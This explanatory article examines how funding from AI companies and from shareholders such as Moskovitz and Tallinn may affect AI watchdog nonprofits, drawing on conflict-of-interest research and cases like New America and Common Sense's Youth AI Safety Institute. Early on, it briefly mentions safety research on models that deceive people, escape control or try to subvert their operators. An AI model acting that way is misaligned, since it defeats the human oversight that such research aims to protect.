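# Funding ties between AI watchdog nonprofits and the companies they scrutinize

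## What AI watchdog nonprofits do and how money can influence them

AI watchdog nonprofits investigate, test, rate or publicly criticize the companies that build AI. Much of this work concerns frontier AI companies, the few that make the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the watchdogs' money comes from these companies and from the investors, founders and employees who have a stake in them. Some watchdogs also get in-kind (non-monetary) support, such as free use of a company's models. Some critics of these ties say the money has softened criticism of Anthropic in particular, while others say it pays for alarm about AI that helps Anthropic.

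*Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, gives the argument for having watchdogs. A company knows its own systems best, and its internal tests are usually more mature than anything outsiders can run. But it may also judge itself more leniently than an outsider would, and it often keeps the results private. The agency concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough.

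### Five kinds of watchdog

Ethics and policy institutes study how AI affects workers, consumers and public life, and propose rules for it. The AI Now Institute, which started in 2017, writes about commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission invited the institute's leaders to be advisers.

Safety research groups do technical work on how models could deceive people or escape human control, and on how to prevent it. Redwood Research, for example, developed methods for safely getting useful work out of a model even if it is trying to subvert its operators. Redwood has also published research jointly with Anthropic, so such a group can collaborate with a company while also criticizing it.

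A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous research, and looks for signs that they might act against their users' intentions. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

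Raters compare companies with one another. Outside experts grade the safety practices of leading developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first in the July 2026 edition with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France) failed.

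Advocacy groups campaign for laws or against particular company decisions. Encode, a student-founded group, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

These categories overlap. The Future of Life Institute both rates companies and runs campaigns, and METR does basic research alongside its company assessments. The categories still matter because what a group with a conflict of interest might hold back depends on what it produces. An evaluator might withhold a test result, a rater might avoid giving a bad grade, and an advocacy group might decide not to start a campaign.

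### Who pays

The largest cost is usually staff. In *FYI*, an older, undated fundraising appeal, METR explained that following companies' increasingly intricate safety arguments meant hiring researchers who might otherwise work at those companies. It said its growth depended on recruiting, which depended partly on fundraising because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. Computing is another cost, since testing an agent properly means running it many times on long tasks, and companies charge for this by the token, a small unit of text. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them.

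Few watchdogs can cover these costs by selling something. The public benefits from a good safety report, but anyone can read it for free once it is out. Policy institutes and advocacy groups have even less to sell. The obvious customer for an evaluation is the company whose model is under test, which is exactly the customer an evaluator should worry about. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, outside evaluations typically happen when a frontier company opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them. Either way the company controls the terms. (All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest of their own in how this market develops.)

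Laws have not yet created many other customers for these nonprofits. California passed a framework in September 2026 for officially designating independent verifiers, but it does not require developers to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits starting in 2028. METR does contract work for the European AI Office, but this brings in only a small part of its income, and donations cover most of the rest.

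Donations to American watchdogs usually involve one or more of four legal forms, each with its own disclosure duties:

- A 501(c)(3) charity takes its name from a section of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. The charity may lobby only to a limited extent and must stay out of election campaigns.
- A 501(c)(4) advocacy group may lobby for its cause without that limit and do some election work, but donors generally get no deduction. Some organisations run one of each. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has a separate Action Fund for lobbying.
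- A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company and mostly gives it away as grants.
- A donor-advised fund is an account at a larger charity. The donor takes the tax deduction on paying in and recommends grants later, often anonymously.

### What a conflict of interest is

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where companies pay for much of the research on their own products. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gave an early version, and a committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on it in 2009. The committee's chapter, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will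 unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one.

The primary interest is the purpose of the job. For a doctor it is the patient's welfare, and for a watchdog it is accurate and candid findings about AI companies. Secondary interests include income, career advancement and favours to friends, and most are legitimate. A watchdog's wish to make payroll next year is a problem only if it outweighs accuracy in decisions about what to publish. Conflict rules focus on money because it is easier to count and regulate than friendship or ambition, which may corrupt just as much. The committee also cited research suggesting that small gifts can sway decisions, and that recipients may not notice the influence.

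Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so identifying one is not a judgment of anyone's character. People with conflicts often reply that outsiders should judge their work and ignore their funding. The committee answered that most people who rely on a professional judgment cannot check it, and those who can may only manage to after the damage is done. It added that many judgments are close calls, where several conclusions are defensible and readers have to trust that the author chose between them for the right reasons. Both points apply with some force to AI evaluation. When an evaluator tests a model before release, almost nobody else can repeat the test.

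Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee's criteria cover the likelihood of undue influence and the possible harm. The likelihood depends on how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the professional has. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. By these criteria, a single small grant to an institute with thirty funders is a minor conflict. A renewable grant is a serious one, even if everyone involved is honest, when it covers half the budget of an evaluator whose methods involve many judgment calls and whose results affect whether a company releases a model.

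A watchdog's actual independence can differ from how independent it appears. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), actual independence requires that evaluators can choose methods, interpret results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They also need the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep working. Perceived independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider has grounds to believe that these conditions are met. A group that takes company money could report honestly and still fail to convince anyone, while a group with no company donors could quietly slant its findings to please a company that employs its friends.

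The National Academies committee considers protecting public confidence a purpose of conflict rules in its own right. But it disliked the common contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, because the contrast implies that there is no real conflict until somebody is biased and invites accusations based on whatever looks odd to an uninformed observer. An objection to a watchdog's funding therefore needs to identify a specific relationship and a plausible way for it to affect the work. Publishing funders' names, as the policy institute Data & Society does under its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023), at least lets outsiders look for both.

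### Five routes from money to findings

Funding can change what a watchdog publishes in different ways, but only direct intervention requires anyone to give an instruction. Each way would leave different evidence.

Funders can influence a field without changing anyone's mind by choosing grantees who already agree with them. Those grantees can then hire staff and hold events, while people who disagree with the funder stay small or leave the field. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined this among foreign policy think tanks, whose funders also have a stake in their conclusions, in *No such thing as a free donation?*. They surveyed the funding of 45 leading think tanks and found that all of them took money from companies that make nuclear weapon systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Based on interviews with nine analysts and four grant managers, they judged this filtering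 to be the most significant form of influence. A single grantee's reports would not reveal it, because the grantee held the same views before the grant. The evidence would be in the funder's whole portfolio, and especially in the applications it rejected, which funders seldom publish.

It is hard to tell whether a company's money changes what a nonprofit says or whether the company funds nonprofits that already agree with it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful attempt to separate the two. It matched public comments on proposed US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts by large companies' foundations. In the year after a gift, the recipient was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. Their comments also resembled each other more than other pairs on the same rule did, and the resemblance was strongest just after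 the gift, even relative to the same pair's own average. A general affinity between donor and recipient cannot explain that timing. Recipients may be selling their opinions, or companies may be spotting exactly when a nonprofit happens to agree with them and giving at that moment. Bertrand and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation, though they questioned how plausible such precise targeting is. They also pointed out that even then, a regulator who does not know about the gift could be misled into treating the two comments as independent, when the company has paid to amplify one of them. The study covers large corporations' foundations and no AI watchdogs, so it is mainly useful here for showing what to look for, which is the timing of comments relative to gifts and similar wording.

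Funding can also determine which subjects get studied. Short project grants tend to confine think tanks to their donors' questions, and dependence on one sponsor makes this worse, according to On Think Tanks' *The price of independence*. An institute could publish accurate, excellent reports on chatbots and children for years but never examine its funder's military contracts because nobody paid for that project. A gap in coverage may suggest this influence if the institute's subjects change as grants begin and end, and groups with different funders cover what it leaves out. Even then, the evidence is weak because organisations specialise for many reasons.

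Staff tend to censor themselves before a grant renewal, because they know when the next funding decision falls and sentences that might annoy the funder start to seem less necessary. All but one or two of the analysts whom Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed admitted to censoring themselves. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry told them that the ministry's main deterrent was its power to refuse future funding. A sample of nine people, some of them found through other interviewees, cannot show how common self-censorship is, and Egeland and Pelopidas did not claim that it could. Evidence of self-censorship would probably appear in drafts that are harsher than the published versions, in criticism that softens before a grant decision and recovers afterwards, and in what former employees say.

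A public change of position after a gift is more visible, but its cause is ambiguous. Bertrand and colleagues describe a $1 million gift, with no strings attached, from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an American association of children's dentists. After the gift, the association went from describing soft drinks as "a significant factor" in tooth decay to describing the evidence as "unclear". The association may have censored itself, but outsiders could not distinguish that from an honest rereading of the evidence.

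Companies can put pressure on an evaluator without donating money, by threatening to cut off the model access it needs for testing. Adan and colleagues draw on work by the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. They counted philanthropic grants as the evaluator's own resources, because the funder cannot withdraw them at will during the funded period, but counted credits from a provider only partly. So pressure from a grant is greatest around renewal, while pressure from free access can come at any time. Signs of such pressure would include a critical report followed by a shorter testing window, withdrawn credits or no invitation to test the next model, or an evaluator consistently treating the companies that give it access more gently.

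Access slightly complicates the medical definition of a conflict of interest. An evaluator may keep quiet about one problem because it sincerely believes that keeping its access will let it catch a worse one later. The National Academies committee would call that a conflict of obligation, a clash between two duties that are both part of the job, rather than a conflict of interest. The two look identical from outside, and an evaluator might not always know which one it has.

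A funder or company can intervene directly by asking for a change, a delay or a cancellation. This appears to be the rarest form of influence, at least in the think tanks that Egeland and Pelopidas studied, but they did find cases. One senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled a whole project, citing pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee had worked at a think tank that closed when its largest donor, a government, stopped paying, and attributed the donor's withdrawal to the group's critical work on nuclear deterrence. Intervention leaves the best evidence, in emails, contract clauses, version histories and resignation letters, but outsiders seldom see any of it without a leak or a lawsuit. Bertrand and colleagues quote a leaked email from an executive at the chemical company Monsanto, which was funding groups to argue against a ban on its weedkiller Roundup. The executive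 wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background".

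## Company money given to AI ethics and policy groups

The simplest funding tie is a grant from an AI company to a group that studies companies like it. Companies that pay for work on AI ethics or child safety usually want people to know, unlike Monsanto, which wanted to stay in the background. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films, apps and AI products for parents, dropped their competing California ballot measures on chatbots and children and announced a joint one. A year earlier, OpenAI's lobbyists had fought a similar bill that Common Sense co-sponsored. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described the partnership's appeal in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, saying that Common Sense has credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust is "incredibly important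 for the societal license to be able to operate".

Lehane was talking about a joint campaign, but the same reasoning applies to grants. A company that funds a respected watchdog can point to the relationship when asked whether it takes safety seriously.

Companies may also want allies in a policy fight. *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021) reports that a document leaked in October 2020 revealed Google's plan to use "academic allies" against European Commission plans for the digital advertising market. Other motives are closer to a watchdog's own. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to a research network on children and AI, and OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* lists better tools for measuring risks as one aim. A company can use such tools to fix its products. One grant can serve all these purposes, so knowing the company's motive would not show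 how the money affects the recipient.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) is the best-known attempt to count company money in AI ethics. Mohamed Abdalla, then a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa Abdalla, of Harvard Medical School, released a first version in October 2020. The paper compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry effort to recruit scientists who would dispute the dangers of second-hand smoke.

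They began by listing all 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Using public websites and CVs, they recorded whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, whether one of the companies had paid for any of the professor's doctoral or postdoctoral training, and whether the professor had ever worked for one, including as an intern or consultant. They coded each answer as yes, no or unknown. If a professor published a CV that mentioned no company money, they coded a no.

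Of the 267 professors, 49 had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Nineteen of these had received direct company funding, 14 had not, and 16 had published too little about their funding to tell. The paper's headline figure of 58% is 19 out of the 33 with known funding. The true share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the other 16 had taken company money, to 71%, if all of them had. When student funding and past jobs are also counted, 32 of 33 (97%) had some financial tie.

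Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", which goes beyond their data. They counted professors as funded if they had received a single award, even early in their careers, and as ethics researchers if they had written a single paper on the subject. Their tables also show that among professors who worked on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known funding had direct company grants, which is also 58%. At these four departments, the companies therefore seem to have funded AI researchers in general rather than targeting those who wrote about ethics. This weakens the suggestion of a campaign to capture critics, although a professor who studies the social effects of Google's products with Google's money has a conflict of interest either way.

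Abdalla and Abdalla base the rest of their argument on history. They used the literature on tobacco to identify four things the industry gained by funding universities, then looked for a counterpart to each in technology.

| What the company gains | Tobacco | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible public image | The industry's research council had spent over $130 million by 1986, mostly on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking | Companies co-founded the Partnership on AI and paid for programmes on fair or responsible AI |
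| Influence over universities and events | Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a Toronto law conference after law students helped bring charges over a tobacco sale to a minor | At least two of the companies were top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, every year from 2015 |
| Influence over research questions | The lawyers who chose projects refused any proposal that acknowledged nicotine was addictive | Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers |
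| Friendly academics | Philip Morris looked for European scientists without tobacco ties to testify against smoking rules | A former Google policy employee described using a professor to influence policy |

The evidence in the last column is weaker. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to hand over internal memos, which show what they intended. For technology companies, Abdalla and Abdalla had sponsorship pages, press investigations and a few leaks. They acknowledged that they could not prove the companies meant to influence academics.

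Some academics thought the comparison went too far. Williams reported that reviewers for another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". Abdalla and Abdalla's argument does not depend on a conspiracy. If funders and applicants have different ideas of what AI ethics is, applicants will adjust their proposals without anyone planning it. But the brothers invited the objection, because they chose tobacco partly for the disgust it provokes. Early readers had told them that peer review was enough protection, and the brothers found that people took conflicts of interest more seriously after thinking about cigarettes. They also conceded that the analogy is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the harm from an algorithm is much harder to trace than a death from lung cancer.

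Google has also inferred bias from a critic's funding. It questioned work by the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit, on the grounds that the group received money from Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google.

### What sponsorship does to findings in medicine

There is better evidence on the effects of sponsorship in medicine, where researchers can compare large numbers of sponsored and unsponsored studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, drew on 75 papers that compared drug or device studies with and without company sponsorship. In the pooled results, sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion in its favour (1.19 to 1.51).

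The sponsored studies were at least as rigorous by the usual measures, and slightly better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. The bias may come from choices that a quality checklist does not catch, such as which rival treatment to test against or how to word the summary.

The gap was far larger in reviews of passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The paper also considered each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, but only industry ties predicted the conclusion.

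The two results differ so much partly because a review depends more on the author's judgment. A trial follows a protocol and produces a number, while a reviewer decides which studies to include and how much weight to give each one. The tobacco industry also sought out scientists who already agreed with it, so the gap that Barnes and Bero found reflects both the effect of the money and the choice of whom to pay.

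A policy report on AI resembles a review more than a trial, since its author also has to choose among contestable evidence. That suggests more room for bias than the Cochrane ratios imply. But neither number applies directly to AI policy reports, because nobody has assembled a large set of them that ask the same question with and without company money. The sponsor's role also differs, since drug companies often design the trials they pay for and hold the data, while a grant to a think tank may just cover overhead such as rent.

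A favourable result is also harder to define. A drug company wants its drug to work, whereas an AI company may want its model to look safe but may also benefit when a watchdog rates a rival badly. Some critics think it also benefits from reports that AI is dangerously powerful. A study that counted only praise for the sponsor would miss these other possible benefits.

Tests of AI models are closer to drug trials. An evaluator can measure, for example, how often a chatbot recognises that a teenager is in crisis, and a second evaluator can repeat the measurement. But companies keep changing their products, so the second evaluator may test a different version. Choosing the prompts and the pass mark also takes judgment, much like choosing the comparison drug in a trial.

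### Three cases from 2017 to 2020

The evidence on AI and technology policy comes from single cases, because there is no large comparison. The best documented case is the dispute at New America, a think tank in Washington. The Intercept (2017) reported that Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chair of Google's parent company Alphabet, had given New America a total of $21 million. New America also housed Open Markets, a team led by Barry Lynn that argued for breaking up concentrated industries, including Google's.

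The trouble began in June 2016, a year before the break, when Open Markets held a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed its case against monopolies. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and asked why nobody had warned Google or Lynn's colleagues about the event. Lynn answered that he had told colleagues and that his team did not normally notify outside companies about its work. Slaughter replied that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and wrote, "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others".

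In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Open Markets published a 150-word statement praising the fine. The New York Times reported that Schmidt complained to Slaughter and that the statement disappeared from New America's website for a while. Within 72 hours of the statement, Slaughter told Lynn that the whole team had to leave, according to a team member's account in The Intercept's *How I Got Fired From a D.C. Think Tank* (2017).

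The two sides disagree about why. According to Fortune (2017), Slaughter emailed Lynn that the decision was "in no way based on the content" of his work, but also accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole". When the story broke in August, New America (2017) published a statement in which she called the suggestion of Google lobbying "absolutely false". By her account, Lynn had repeatedly refused to follow the think tank's standards of openness and collegiality. She said she had spent two months trying to make Open Markets an independent programme, as New America had done with others, and dismissed Lynn when that failed. She added that, after more than ten years, Google already knew the team's views.

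Lynn denied behaving unprofessionally. He wrote to Slaughter that he understood from their conversation in June that Google's reaction to the statement was the reason for the split. In Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), a colleague, Sarah Miller, described a message from Schmidt to Slaughter, but she had learned of it from Lynn, who had learned of it from Slaughter.

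The published emails show New America's chief executive telling a critic of Google that his work was putting his colleagues' funding at risk, at a time when she wanted more money from Google. They contain no request from Google to remove anyone. Her warning was pressure from inside the grantee, whether or not Schmidt ever complained. The team had spent ten years at New America, which is evidence that Google's money did not buy silence from the start. The money may have started to matter only when the team became influential. Open Markets continued independently as the Open Markets Institute, which says it accepts no money from for-profit corporations.

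Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were among the companies that founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practices for AI. It brought in nonprofits such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Amnesty International. Abdalla and Abdalla compared the Partnership to the tobacco industry's research council, arguing that the nonprofits' names made the companies look accountable while the nonprofits had no real say. Their evidence included a statement, which they attributed to members in general, that "neither ACLU nor MIT nor any other nonprofit has any power in this partnership". VentureBeat traced the statement to one person at the MIT Media Lab, whom a doctoral student had quoted in The Intercept.

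Access Now, a digital rights group, gave firmer evidence when it resigned from the Partnership in 2020. It had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society "on a systematic basis". Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's director, told VentureBeat that changing large technology companies' behaviour takes time.

Access Now published its reasons for resigning, which is evidence that membership had not silenced it. Its complaint was about a different problem, in which a nonprofit can speak freely inside a company-funded body and still lend the companies its reputation while they change nothing. The Partnership continued after Access Now left, with money from both companies and foundations.

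Far less is public about the third case. In January 2019 Facebook announced $7.5 million over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich, which it described as independent. Critics saw an attempt to buy goodwill after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The original five years ended in 2024, and the institute has continued since. No emails like New America's have come out, but those came out only because of a public firing, so their absence here is weak evidence that Facebook had no influence. The payment terms would be more informative, because if Facebook could stop paying after any year, the institute faced a renewal decision every year instead of only at the end.

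### The Youth AI Safety Institute

In May 2026, Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which uses company money to test AI products that children use, including the funders' own, and publishes ratings for parents. The institute has an annual budget of $20 million, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026).

Common Sense Media (2026) named three "industry-related" funders at the launch: Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. The other donors were mostly financiers and family foundations. By December 2026 the list on the institute's website also included the Hewlett Foundation and the Bezos Family Foundation, which the parents of Amazon's founder started. The institute classifies the Bezos foundation as philanthropic. The list gives no amounts, so outsiders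 cannot tell whether the AI companies pay for a small part of the budget or most of it. The seriousness of the conflict depends heavily on that share.

Common Sense Media discloses on the same page that some funders "make AI products that we test", and states that the institute "maintains complete editorial independence over published results". Current employees and affiliates of funders cannot sit on the institute's board of advisers. Former ones can, and one adviser used to run AI at Apple and at Google. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the institute asks a company for information before testing and finishes the assessment whether or not the company responds. The company sees the findings before publication and can point out factual errors, but it cannot approve or edit anything.

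These rules deal with direct intervention but do less about self-censorship, because the institute leaves a lot to its researchers' judgment. The researchers pose as teenagers of various kinds and hold long conversations with each product. The most severe dangers have numerical thresholds. For example, a chatbot currently has to detect at least 95% of clear statements that a user is in crisis. But the overall rating reflects the judgment of researchers and advisers, and is "not the mechanical output of a formula". That is a sensible way to rate a chatbot, but by the National Academies committee's criteria it also makes a conflict of interest more serious, because a researcher torn between "moderate" and "high" has to use their own judgment.

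Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense's AI work and was Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff, answered the conflict-of-interest question in the interview with Hendrix. He said companies have no say in the institute's tests, results or publications. He added that Common Sense has been rating their products for 20 years and that the companies yell at it all the time. He thought it would be great if the government did this work, but said the current one was not inclined to do it. He asked people to judge the institute by its record.

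The record so far, from the ratings that Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* and its other pages list, looks like this:

| Product | Company | Company or its foundation funds the institute | Rating | Before or after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Yes | Moderate risk | Before |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Yes | High risk | Before |
| Sora (video generator) | OpenAI | Yes | Unacceptable risk | Before |
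| Gemini (under-13 and teen versions) | Google | No | High risk | Before |
| Meta AI | Meta | No | Unacceptable risk | Before |
| Grok | xAI | No | Unacceptable risk | Before |
| Google Search AI features | Google | No | Unacceptable risk | After |

Claude, made by Anthropic, a funder, received the only "moderate" rating among these products. This could suggest favouritism, but it may have another explanation. The institute gives more weight to failures in products that reach huge numbers of children. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that Anthropic restricts Claude to adults and that relatively few teenagers report using it directly. OpenAI's poor ratings also count against simple favouritism, as does a November 2025 report in which Common Sense Media (2025) found ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all unsafe for teenagers who want mental health support.

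But all the ratings of funders' products in the table date from before the launch, so they provide little evidence of the funding's effect. Common Sense rated Claude only six weeks before it announced Anthropic's support, and it has not said when the funding talks began. The only product in the table with a later rating belongs to Google, which is not a funder. The institute's next review of ChatGPT or Claude will be a better test, especially if the product has got worse.

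Common Sense has a second relationship with OpenAI through the ballot measure. Common Sense Media (2025) had given ChatGPT and Sora their poor ratings in October 2025. The joint measure followed in January 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's support for the institute came in May. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that other child safety groups criticized the measure as too weak. In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined a coalition that called on OpenAI to withdraw it. EPIC (2026) said that the measure "was designed to protect OpenAI, not children" and would limit families' ability to sue. At the time, at least seven families were suing OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

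Reed says the institute will not do advocacy and that Common Sense will keep pushing for strong rules. The separation makes sense, but the institute and the advocacy work belong to the same nonprofit. If OpenAI's money or friendship influences Common Sense, it could affect which laws the group supports without softening its product ratings, and people who check only the ratings would miss it.

### Anthropic's fellows in nonprofits

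Anthropic pays for staff as well as research. Claude Corps, a $150 million programme announced in June 2026, will place 1,000 early-career workers in American nonprofits for a year to help them use AI. The first group of about 100 was due to start in October 2026. Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows* sets out the terms. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches technical skills, employs the fellows at $85,000 a year, and the host directs their daily work. Anthropic funds the programme, leads its strategy and helps select the fellows. Hosts also get up to $2,500 in Claude credits, and Anthropic has promised $10,000 grants to at least 400 of them. Most hosts have two fellows, so a typical host receives more than $180,000 in help a year.

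In *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, objected that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". Looking beyond the fellows, she argued that AI companies should not decide how to regulate themselves or what their charity should achieve, and that governments should do their own research on the harms and benefits of AI.

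Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, did not answer DeVaan directly, but her other remarks in the article are a partial reply. She said Anthropic runs its research and business teams separately, its researchers sometimes report that "AI is doing bad things", and the company wants to be open about this. She also said nobody can understand how AI will disrupt society without studying it and publishing the results. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's own research, but it does not address DeVaan's complaint that the company chooses what to study and whom to help.

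The programme's fields include food banks, housing, veterans' services and job training. Few such groups monitor Anthropic, so the henhouse line does not describe the fellows very well. The criticism applies better to a separate $200 million donation that Anthropic announced to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. That money will first go to studying the problems AI adoption creates, so Anthropic will be funding research on harm that its own products may cause. The tobacco industry's research council did that too, although nobody has shown that Anthropic is steering researchers away from awkward questions as the council did.

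The fellows may still matter for AI policy, because the nonprofits that echoed their donors in Bertrand and colleagues' study were mostly ordinary charities too. Hundreds of charities with Anthropic-funded staff and workflows built around Claude could come to support Anthropic's positions when a regulator asks for comments on AI. There is no evidence yet that this has happened or that Anthropic intends it. Researchers could check fairly easily by comparing the host charities' comments on AI rules before and after their fellows arrive, and by comparing them with comments from similar charities that had no fellows.

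### Groups that refuse company money

Some researchers and watchdogs refuse company money. In 2020 the computer scientist Rediet Abebe, a co-founder of the group Black in AI, said she would not take funding from Google. She said one person might be able to keep their work separate from its funding. But if many people take money from the same source, she told a conference panel, "there's going to be a communal shift" towards work that serves the funder.

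The AI Now Institute does not take corporate donations. Neither does the Open Markets Institute, whose founders left New America, a think tank funded partly by Google, in 2017 after criticizing the company. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) also grew out of a dispute with Google. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. A year later she founded DAIR with $3.7 million from foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, so that researchers could study AI outside the companies that build it.

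Refusing company grants removes the worry that a watchdog will go easy on a company in the hope of more money, but it does not remove every tie. When Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now, Crawford worked at Microsoft and Whittaker at Google. Foundations have preferences too, and an institute that rules out company money may depend more heavily on the few funders that remain.

Giving up industry money can also leave a group with much less to spend. Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that whoever gives it up first is the most likely to get hurt, since everyone else keeps taking it. DAIR's founding grants, which had to last for years, came to less than a fifth of what the Youth AI Safety Institute plans to spend in one year.

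## Grants from donors who own shares in AI companies

A watchdog that refuses grants from AI companies can still depend on a donor who owns shares in one. If the donor funds the watchdog from that wealth, or gives the shares to a foundation that funds it, the watchdog's future income depends to some degree on the value of a company it may have to criticize. The watchdog's list of funders will usually name only the foundation, so outsiders have to trace the money back to the donor and the company themselves.

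The most important donors here, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and gives his money away with his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares about a year later. After FTX collapsed, its estate sold the stake in 2024 to repay customers, as Fortune (2025) reported. This stake is separate from the one that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away, which press reports also put at $500 million.

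### Moskovitz, Tuna and Coefficient Giving

The couple's money passes through two organisations. Good Ventures, their private foundation, holds the assets and pays for many of the grants. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, looks for grantees and recommends how much to give them. Good Ventures does not take applications, so an AI safety group that wants its money has to convince Coefficient Giving's staff.

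Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Much of this money is unrelated to AI, including $1 billion of the 2026 total for global health charities. But the AI grants are large by the standards of the field. Granted AI, a commercial directory of foundations, lists 2023 grants from Good Ventures of $17.9 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $10.5 million to the RAND Corporation and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety.

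The directory also tells applicants that AI safety organisations have "essentially no comparable alternative" of this size. It sells its services to grant seekers, but its claim is consistent with the grant figures. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to a single group, Redwood Research, almost as much as the $41 million that Tallinn's main grant programme gave out in all of 2024.

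Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that safety organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He was defending the funding, since governments move slowly and have had trouble keeping technical staff. It also means that many of these groups would have few other funders if Coefficient Giving turned them down. The organisation's reach may grow further, because in November 2025 it formally began offering advice to other major donors, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported.

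### What the Anthropic stake is worth

Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic from their personal holdings into "a nonprofit vehicle" that would reinvest the returns.

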